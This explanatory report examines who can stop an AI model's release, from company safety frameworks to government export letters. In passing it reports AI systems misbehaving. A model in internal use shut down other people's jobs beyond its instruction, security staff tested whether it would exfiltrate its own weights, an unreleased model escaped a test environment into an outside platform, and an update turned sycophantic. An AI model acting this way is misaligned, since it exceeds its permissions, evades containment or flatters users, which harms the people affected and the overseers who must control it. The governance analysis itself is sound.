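# Who can veto an AI model's deployment, and how their definitions of failure become release gates

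## What a release decision is, and what it means to veto one

A release decision is a company's choice to let a new group of people use an AI model. Companies tend to release a model in stages, though from outside it looks like a single event. Staff usually get the model first, then perhaps a few outside partners or a small sample of customers, and then everyone else. Somebody has to agree to each stage, and a person who can veto the release at one stage may have no say at the next.

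### From training to general release

The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) lists the stages for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The first is continued training, followed by small-scale deployment, such as use by the company's own staff. Next is large-scale deployment, such as public release through an API, which lets outside software call the model. A company may then extend the model by giving it tools or internet access. The last stage is irreversible deployment, such as publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, for anyone to download. The government advised companies to deploy models on a small scale before a large one, and to make reversible deployments before irreversible ones, so that they can notice harm and deal with it before it spreads.

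Training counts as a stage because a model can already run code, and be stolen, before it has any customers. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security and monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Part of the reason was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

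Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, describes in detail how the model moved from training to internal use. With earlier models, Anthropic had let staff start using a version as soon as the tests it ran during training looked good enough. This time it kept the model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours and gave it only to a small testing group. A team of alignment, interpretability and security staff ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. For example, they replayed a week of real requests that colleagues had made to coding agents, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights. Research leaders reviewed the team's recommendation and lifted the block, and the first version went to staff on February 24.

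The check missed the worst problems. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it shut down every similar job that other people were running. Anthropic concluded that the 24-hour window had led testers to focus on the most blatant failures, and that they had not tested the model enough on long tasks, where the problems appeared. It still found the check worthwhile and plans to repeat it.

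*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, concluded that governance of this stage appeared to be absent. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, still found that outsiders knew far less about how companies decide on internal deployments than about how they decide on external ones. This gap is worrying partly because, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, companies increasingly use their highly capable models to automate AI research.

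Anthropic then offered limited access to Mythos Preview. Organisations that maintain important software could use the model, but only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic decided against general release because the skill that lets a defender find a flaw also lets an attacker exploit it.

So approval at one stage is weak grounds for approval at the next. The people who bear the risk change from staff to partners to the public, and the company's ability to withdraw the model changes too. The evidence also changes, because wider use reveals behaviour that tests missed. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that raises concerns about AI risk, objected in Fortune (2025) that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful abilities before a company has fully dealt with them. The Mythos case gives some support to both views, since staged release revealed the problems by letting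 them happen.

### Five powers that go by the name of veto

Strictly, a veto is the power to stop a release that others want. People also use the word for several weaker powers, and for one that applies only after a release.

The weakest power over a release is the power to advise against it. In April 2025 OpenAI was about to update GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version, but some of the company's expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The testers could only advise, and OpenAI launched the update anyway. It turned out to be sycophantic, flattering people, validating their doubts and encouraging their impulsive plans. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

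Delay is stronger. OpenAI told Axios in August 2026 that it would slow work on Astra and expand testing before any release, until it had the right safeguards (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A delay leaves the final decision open, but because a model can be out of date within months, a delay with no end date has much the same effect as a refusal.

Another power is to attach conditions to a release. Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview on the condition that they use it for cybersecurity. In such cases the release goes ahead in a narrower form, and people argue instead about what burdens the conditions impose and who checks compliance.

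A veto in the strict sense is an outright refusal, which is harder to find in the public record than one might expect. Anthropic refused general release for Mythos Preview, but a company that declines to release its own model has not necessarily vetoed anything. A veto requires that someone wanted the release and was overruled. A good test of a supposed veto is whether the model is still released when the holder says no and the chief executive says yes, because in that case the holder is only an adviser.

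The fifth power is reversal. OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. They could do this because the model ran on computers OpenAI controlled, whereas a company that has published a model's weights cannot recall them. Even a quick reversal doesn't help people who have already taken the model's bad advice.

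### Gates, limits, safeguards and residual risk

Suppose a swimming pool lets children into the deep end only if they can swim two lengths without stopping. The swimming test is a gate, and two lengths is the limit. A lifeguard watching the water is a safeguard. Some children who pass the test will still get into difficulty, and the lifeguard will not reach all of them in time. This remaining danger is the residual risk. The test doesn't settle whether that risk is acceptable, so the pool's managers have to decide.

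The terms mean much the same in AI. A release gate is a check a model must pass before it moves to a wider group of users. A limit is the number a test result must stay within for the model to pass, such as the maximum share of dangerous requests it may answer. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely or less serious, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, or restricting who has access. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

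A test is a gate only if failing it holds the model back. Companies run many tests that are not gates, so readers can learn little from a long list of evaluations about what could have stopped a release. At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had what it called blocking evaluations, mostly about direct harm by malicious users. It also measured hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to stop a launch. It had no deployment test for sycophancy.

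Adding a safeguard changes the risk that the company measured, so the UK government recommended a second assessment once safeguards are in place, to find out how much risk remains. Ziosi and colleagues describe the same procedure as a loop, familiar from older safety standards. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company either adds more safeguards and assesses again, halts the deployment, or recalls a model that is already released.

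### Frontier safety frameworks and system cards

A frontier safety framework is a company's published rules for assessing and containing severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a typical example, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each area, it defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for instance, if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the higher "Critical" level, the rules also apply during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

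How much a threshold binds depends on how sure the company must be that a model has crossed it. The 2025 text called for OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, it paused much of the work and continued some of it under stricter security.

A system card is the document in which a company reports what it found when it tested a particular model, whereas its published framework sets out rules in advance. The card for Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages and covers the release decision, tests for dangerous abilities, the model's tendency to misbehave, and ordinary performance. Anthropic states in a footnote that its decision against general release, the most prominent refusal in this section, did not stem from the framework's requirements.

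### From voluntary policies to legal requirements

The idea took shape in 2023. METR (then called ARC Evals), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had been consulting with several parties on what it called responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a developer specifies what level of ability it can handle safely with its current protections and when it would have to stop. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) named five things a good policy should cover: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. People who disagreed about the danger could still support such a policy because, if the tests are accurate, development halts where dangerous abilities appear and continues otherwise.

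METR was not sure anyone could build tests that caught early warnings without constant false alarms. It also worried that careful companies would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, so it suggested an exception. A developer that had exhausted other ways to deal with unacceptable risk from its rivals might in some scenarios continue scaling, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that this was no longer safe. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

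Anthropic had published the first version of its policy a week earlier, on September 19, 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it highlighted its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. OpenAI followed in late 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Google DeepMind also had a framework by the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies agreed to adopt such rules, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). METR's updated *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025.

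Legislators then made the practice mandatory. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, set the first enforceable US rules for the most advanced AI systems (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law?*). Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. METR (2026) summarises similar requirements in the European Union, where enforcement began in August 2026, and in New York and Illinois, whose laws take effect in 2027.

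*Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the more ambitious state AI bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the company writes that framework, and companies revise theirs often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4.

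### Failures outside the frameworks

Most harms from AI models are far smaller than the ones these frameworks cover. OpenAI reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm is also plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A chatbot that gives someone the wrong dose of a medicine may kill that person, but this harm is still far below the threshold, as is flattery. In 2025 OpenAI also chose to handle persuasion outside its framework, through usage rules and its written principles for how models should behave, although the EU's code of practice for AI developers includes harmful manipulation among the risks they must assess.

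Product launch reviews, a company's routine checks before it ships an update, deal with ordinary failures instead. OpenAI's review of GPT-4o combined automated tests, hands-on sessions with experienced staff (known in the company as "vibe checks"), safety tests, and a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI later admitted that its process for reviewing general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than the one for the severe risks it tracks. It promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a rough measure or a tester's judgement and the user trials look good. Some testers had thought GPT-4o felt off, and under this rule their concerns might have stopped the launch.

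## Who inside a company can stop a release

The testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt off could only advise. Companies have a more formal process for the severe risks in their safety frameworks. Usually, staff test the model and write up the results, reviewers give an opinion, executives decide, and the board of directors may be able to overrule the executives. Few people below the board hold a veto in the strict sense, because most of those who can object report to the executives, who are free to proceed anyway.

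### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI describes its procedure in the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, mostly in Appendix B. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests before deployment. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to read them. For a model that needs safeguards, they also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence those safeguards work, and the risk that remains. OpenAI does not name the team that writes either report.

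Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude from the Capabilities Report that the model has crossed a capability threshold, that it has not, or that the group needs more evidence, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. It can respond to the Safeguards Report by recommending deployment, asking for more proof that the safeguards work, or finding them inadequate and suggesting stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI wants the group to keep its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

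The group itself approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a dangerous ability could lead to severe harm, and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. The second decision gives it real power, because a model outside the framework needs neither report.

The group only advises on the release. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning it cannot hold up a release by withholding its opinion, because leadership may decide without it. If the chief executive approves a release that the group opposes, it goes ahead unless the board intervenes.

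The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. It can review them and demand reports from executives, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. When OpenAI made the committee independent in September 2024, The Decoder reported that senior managers would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases. Together with the full board, it could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were the chief executive of Quora, a retired US Army general and a former general counsel of Sony.

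The committee gained a stronger power in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business. Delaware's attorney general, who had reviewed the restructuring, announced that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release that the company's own thresholds would allow. This is a veto in the strict sense, provided the committee hears about a release in time. The framework doesn't require executives to wait for the committee, so the board could act after people have already used the model.

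### Whether OpenAI's rules are still in force

In the summer of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current text, but gave no date for a new version.

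The April 2025 framework was still in use two weeks later, on September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* linked to it and classed Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI (2026) also applied the Preparedness Framework in the system card for GPT-6 Astra when it released the model. In 2025 the company had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra seems to have reached that level before the update.

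In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to deployment. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December, so the decision rights set out in April 2025 are still the best guide to who can stop a release. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, and leadership then decides, as it would for a release.

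OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk. The document refers readers back to Appendix B for who makes that decision.

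Under the newer document, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which provides the models in the EU, oversees their most serious risks there. OpenAI does not specify whether this oversight includes the power to stop a European release. The Irish board and the Safety and Security Committee also see material changes to the document, and OpenAI must publish those changes, with its reasons, within 30 days.

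### Anthropic's shared decision

At Anthropic, the chief executive has shared the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member whose job is to make sure that the company designs and follows its Responsible Scaling Policy properly. Under version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, staff wrote reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, much as at OpenAI, and the reports went to both of them. The officer's duties included approving decisions to train or deploy a model.

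On paper, that made the officer's consent necessary, a power OpenAI's advisory group lacks. But the policy did not specify what would happen if the officer and the chief executive disagreed. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Someone with that standing can refuse a chief executive and keep his job, but Kaplan also has a large stake in the company's success.

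If the two decided to deploy, they first had to send their decision, the underlying report and any feedback on it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who can choose some of the company's directors. It had no vote on individual releases. It could advise on policy changes, which needed the board's approval, and over time it could put different people on the board, but that is a slow way to influence a release that may be days away. A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can also change the trust's powers without its consent.

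Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. The main change concerned when the company must stop. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to hold a model back if the required safeguards were not ready, with narrow exceptions. Version 2.2, for example, let the company lower its requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and put more weight on regular public risk reports. Anthropic argued that a careful developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to less careful ones.

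Under the old policy, an officer who objected to a release could point to a safeguard that the company had promised and not delivered. The new policy makes fewer fixed promises, so the officer more often has to persuade colleagues that a risk is too high. Judgement can also make a company more cautious than its rules require. Anthropic, for example, withheld Mythos Preview from general release without being required to.

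### The five companies compared

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta have published less about who decides. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, a model that has reached one of the framework's capability thresholds needs a safety case, a structured argument that its risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release. The company named several such bodies, including its AGI Safety Council. Meta's framework of the same month leaves the decision to senior decision-makers, who review findings from internal and outside researchers. Microsoft promised that month to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce.

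The table shows the arrangements as of the dates given. OpenAI's arrangements still appear to be in force. Anthropic has replaced its version, and later versions from the other three may assign the roles differently.

| Company and date of framework | Who assembles the evidence | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Staff, in two reports | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The board; its safety committee can also halt a release |
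| Anthropic, May 2025 | Staff, in two reports | No fixed body; colleagues and sometimes outsiders comment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Unclear; the board and the trust receive the decision before release |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Staff, in a safety case | Unclear | An internal governance body, such as the AGI Safety Council | Unclear |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff, with outside experts where appropriate | Unclear | Company executives | Unclear; the framework falls under the board's general oversight |
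| Meta, February 2025 | Internal and outside researchers | Unclear | Senior-level decision-makers | Unclear |

The gaps in the last column are typical of the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk governance was 20%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive post dedicated to risk. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, meaning checks by staff who report separately from the people they examine.

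These scores measure what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. A vague document is still a problem, because an employee who wants to object cannot easily show that anyone has broken a rule.

### What legal, security and product teams can block

Most model updates fall far short of a dangerous capability threshold, so the people who could stop them are those in ordinary launch reviews. Companies have said little about these reviews. In its account of the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI was unusually frank about the checks it ran but didn't say which managers could have blocked the release.

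OpenAI's 2026 governance framework gives its lawyers a role in maintaining and enforcing the rules, but no stated power to block a launch. The legal department manages changes to the framework, and legal and compliance reviews check that risk staff follow it. California law gives the lawyers leverage because a company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. If a general counsel warns that a release would break the framework, executives may still decide to accept the risk of a fine.

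Security teams have firmer powers, at least over the systems that a model runs on. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure, and says that access to highly capable models may need extra approvals. Someone who withholds one of these approvals can delay work without any formal say over the release.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave its staff a more direct power to stop a running model. OpenAI now monitors training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

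Under the rule, which covers work inside the company, an unresolved alarm stops the work, but under the release procedure, an undecided advisory group cannot stop a launch. One reason may be that a pause in a training run does little harm and is easy to undo, while a missed launch date affects customers and revenue. The company could still use a similar default for releases, keeping a model in-house until the reviewers had reported or a fixed deadline had passed.

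Product owners, the managers responsible for a particular service, have the least clear authority to stop a release. They can presumably hold back their own products, but OpenAI gives them no role in either of its frameworks. It is undocumented whether the manager of a health product, for example, could block a new model that performs worse on medical questions. That probably depends on whether the company can keep the old model running for that product alone.

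### How independent the reviewers are

Banks faced a version of this problem earlier. They rely on statistical models to estimate losses on loans and investments, and the people who build a model have reasons to defend it. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US regulator issued guidance (SR 11-7 at the Fed) centered on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. US regulators replaced the guidance in 2026, but its account of what makes a challenge effective is still useful for judging reviewers at AI companies.

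According to the 2011 guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives when they are separate from the developers and when finding fault doesn't reduce their pay. They need the technical skill to understand the model. Their influence comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers. The regulators also wanted a bank's control staff to have the authority to restrict a model's use. Those staff could allow temporary exceptions, but only with further controls, such as deadlines for finishing the review.

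OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the competence to assess a model, since its members know the company's systems, can demand deeper tests, and can ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence. Their incentives to object are weaker. OpenAI leadership appoints the members and the chair, and members serve for one year unless leadership reappoints them. OpenAI says this is meant to combine experience with fresh perspectives, but it also lets leadership wait for a troublesome member's term to end instead of dismissing them. A member who hopes to stay, or who has another job under the same executives, has a reason to limit their objections.

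The group's influence depends heavily on who learns of its advice. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and its recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the framework. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for releasing the model. It does not promise to tell the public when executives have overruled the group, which is probably what outsiders would most like to know.

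Reviewers also need the right evidence early enough to use it. The framework sets no minimum time between the group receiving a report and the release, and the group can only review what staff have thought to measure. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Without monitoring, even an independent reviewer with full authority would have had no alert to act on.

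The board committee is more independent of the chief executive, who cannot simply dismiss a director, but it is further from the work. Its members have other careers, and much of what they know about a model comes from the managers whose decisions they are supposed to check. They may also find it hard to use their formal power over those managers. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. That dispute was not about blocking a particular model, but any director thinking of halting a major release is likely to remember it.

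OpenAI has recently let outsiders look more closely. In November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would independently evaluate OpenAI's models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements include a process for resolving disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These assessors don't depend on OpenAI's executives for promotion, although they do depend on the company for access. Their job is to evaluate, so someone with authority still has to act on what they find.

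### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

The people who gather the evidence matter as much as those who review it. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a preparedness team focused on identifying, forecasting and quantifying dangerous capabilities and potential catastrophic risks, and a Safety Advisory Group that evaluated risk levels, thresholds and safeguards.

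In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Constantin (2026) relayed in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that responsibility had passed to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological risk and cybersecurity, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Constantin objected that no single team could now see all the risks together.

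OpenAI rejected this account the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web. The company had leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted it should have sought comment before publishing. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

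OpenAI and the Financial Times both describe specialists in charge of separate risks, but they disagree over whether those specialists still form a team. The dispute is partly about wording, but the answer could affect a release. For example, a model might be slightly worrying in both biology and hacking, and each specialist might find the risk in their own field just about tolerable. Somebody then has to ask whether the combination is tolerable too. On OpenAI's account, Jain would do this, and the Safety Advisory Group would then review the combined risk again. On the Financial Times' account, the team that used to bring the evidence together has gone. The final decision-maker is unchanged in both accounts.

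### The case for leaving the last word with executives

There are decent reasons to hesitate before giving safety reviewers a veto. A reviewer whose only job is to prevent harm will get the blame for a bad release and rarely any credit for a good one, so refusing is often the safest choice for the reviewer. But refusing can also do harm. If a new model is better at finding security flaws before criminals do, or makes fewer mistakes than the one it would replace, people are worse off while it is delayed. An executive is better placed to weigh that harm against the risk of releasing the model.

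Executives also control the means of fixing a problem. At OpenAI, the leaders who decide on a release must also provide the resources for safeguards, so they can respond to an objection by moving engineers or postponing another product. One identifiable person is also easier to hold responsible than a committee. If a reviewer can veto a launch, an executive may come to treat the reviewer's approval as proof that the model is safe and stop thinking about the danger.

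A veto can also fail without attracting notice. If one official can stop a product worth billions of dollars, executives have a strong reason to choose an agreeable official or to narrow what that person reviews. An adviser without a veto threatens executives less and may be allowed to review more. A group that must give its approval can also block a release just by failing to agree, even if none of its members would defend a refusal. OpenAI's filibuster rule addresses this problem.

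These arguments are strongest when a mistake does limited harm and the company can correct it. They are much weaker for a model that could help kill thousands of people, or one whose weights the company plans to publish. Executives gain a great deal from a successful launch, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people outside the company. Competition adds to the pressure to release, since a chief executive who waits may lose customers to a rival. Stelling and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries use independent oversight to keep commercial pressure from overriding safety.

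A company can let executives make the final decision on a release without letting them make it in private. Anthropic's 2025 policy came close to this by requiring the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to send the board and the trust their decision, along with the feedback on it, before a deployment went ahead. OpenAI could similarly require leadership to explain in writing why it was overruling the Safety Advisory Group, and to give the board committee a few days to respond before release. The group still could not delay a release indefinitely, and the chief executive could still approve it. But the committee, which has the power to halt a release, would learn of the objection while it could still prevent the harm.

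## Governments, partners and customers who can stop or delay a release

In June 2026, the US government held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6 when the company was ready to release it. Two White House offices, responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to start with a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, a reference to the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos models.

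### What OpenAI did, and whether it had to

OpenAI agreed. In a memo to employees reported by The Information, Altman described officials as "approving access customer by customer" throughout the preview. OpenAI's public statement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), mentioned only "trusted partners" whose participation the company had shared with the government. About 20 companies got access on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had known it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer.

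OpenAI's own rules did not require this, since the company had judged the model below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It called the preview a short-term step and objected that such a process kept the best tools from cybersecurity defenders and others. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

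The request itself had no legal force. On June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directing agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The framework would let developers give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials. The agencies had not finished it in June. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release.

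So OpenAI could lawfully have refused. But it had just seen what the government could do to a competitor.

### The export-control letter to Anthropic

On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two models the company had already released. The requirement applied even to foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

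Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that officials have sent such letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips to China, but never one this broad. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) raised several doubts about the letter's legality. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had advised that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked that power. The letter also restricted foreigners of every nationality, although the rule it relied on concerns military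 intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia.

Anthropic also disputed the evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the model's safeguards. It said it had watched a demonstration in which the technique revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, and had found that other public models could identify them without a bypass. The government has not published its side, so outsiders can't judge who was right.

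On June 26 Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It ended the restrictions on both models on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. By then an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the letter. Because the restrictions are gone, a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

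For 18 days, this was a veto in the strict sense, although it came after the launch. Trump's order did not prevent it because, although the order creates no licensing requirement, it leaves agencies with whatever powers they already have by law. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, treats the letter as an implicit threat behind every later request in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That is plausible, but OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic received its letter, so it probably didn't cooperate only out of fear.

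The White House announced on August 3 that its voluntary AI testing framework was final, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or a start date. The framework was still secret in mid-October, so the public couldn't tell what test result, if any, would delay a release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the unknowns.

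### What the law allows in Europe and California

Most other outsiders can act only after a release, or only over their own use of a model.

| Outsider | Instrument | Power before release | Power after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Request | Delay or conditions, if the company agrees | The same |
| US Commerce Department | Export-control letter | Untested | Restriction, on disputed legal grounds |
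| European Commission | Measures under the EU AI Act | No approval step | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California | Fines under SB 53 | No approval step | Fines, but no power to recall |
| Data protection authorities in the EU | Orders to stop using personal data | Rarely relevant | Can force a service offline in their country |
| Commercial partner | Contract | Approval, if the contract grants it | Can stop offering the model |
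| Business customer | Choice of version | None over the general release | Can refuse it for its own use |

The European Commission has the clearest legal power over releases, although providers don't need its approval to launch a model. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and Article 93 lets it ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any promises the provider offers there binding. The law calls the final step a request, as the White House did with GPT-5.6, but a provider that ignores the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

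California's SB 53 is weaker. Large developers must publish their frameworks and report serious incidents, but the state doesn't approve models. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise, while public bodies check their claims. The report argues that this produces evidence for better laws later. The law does little to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model next week, unless the release would break the company's own framework and the prospect of a fine deters it.

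### Three bills in Congress

Congress may go further. By December 4, 2026, members had put forward three serious proposals, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. The proposals would not override stronger state laws.

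Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see it as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the original version in July, with national standards for audits and incident reports that would spare companies from following different rules in different states, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, one of its first cosponsors, has since revised it, and her version sets no binding federal safety standards.

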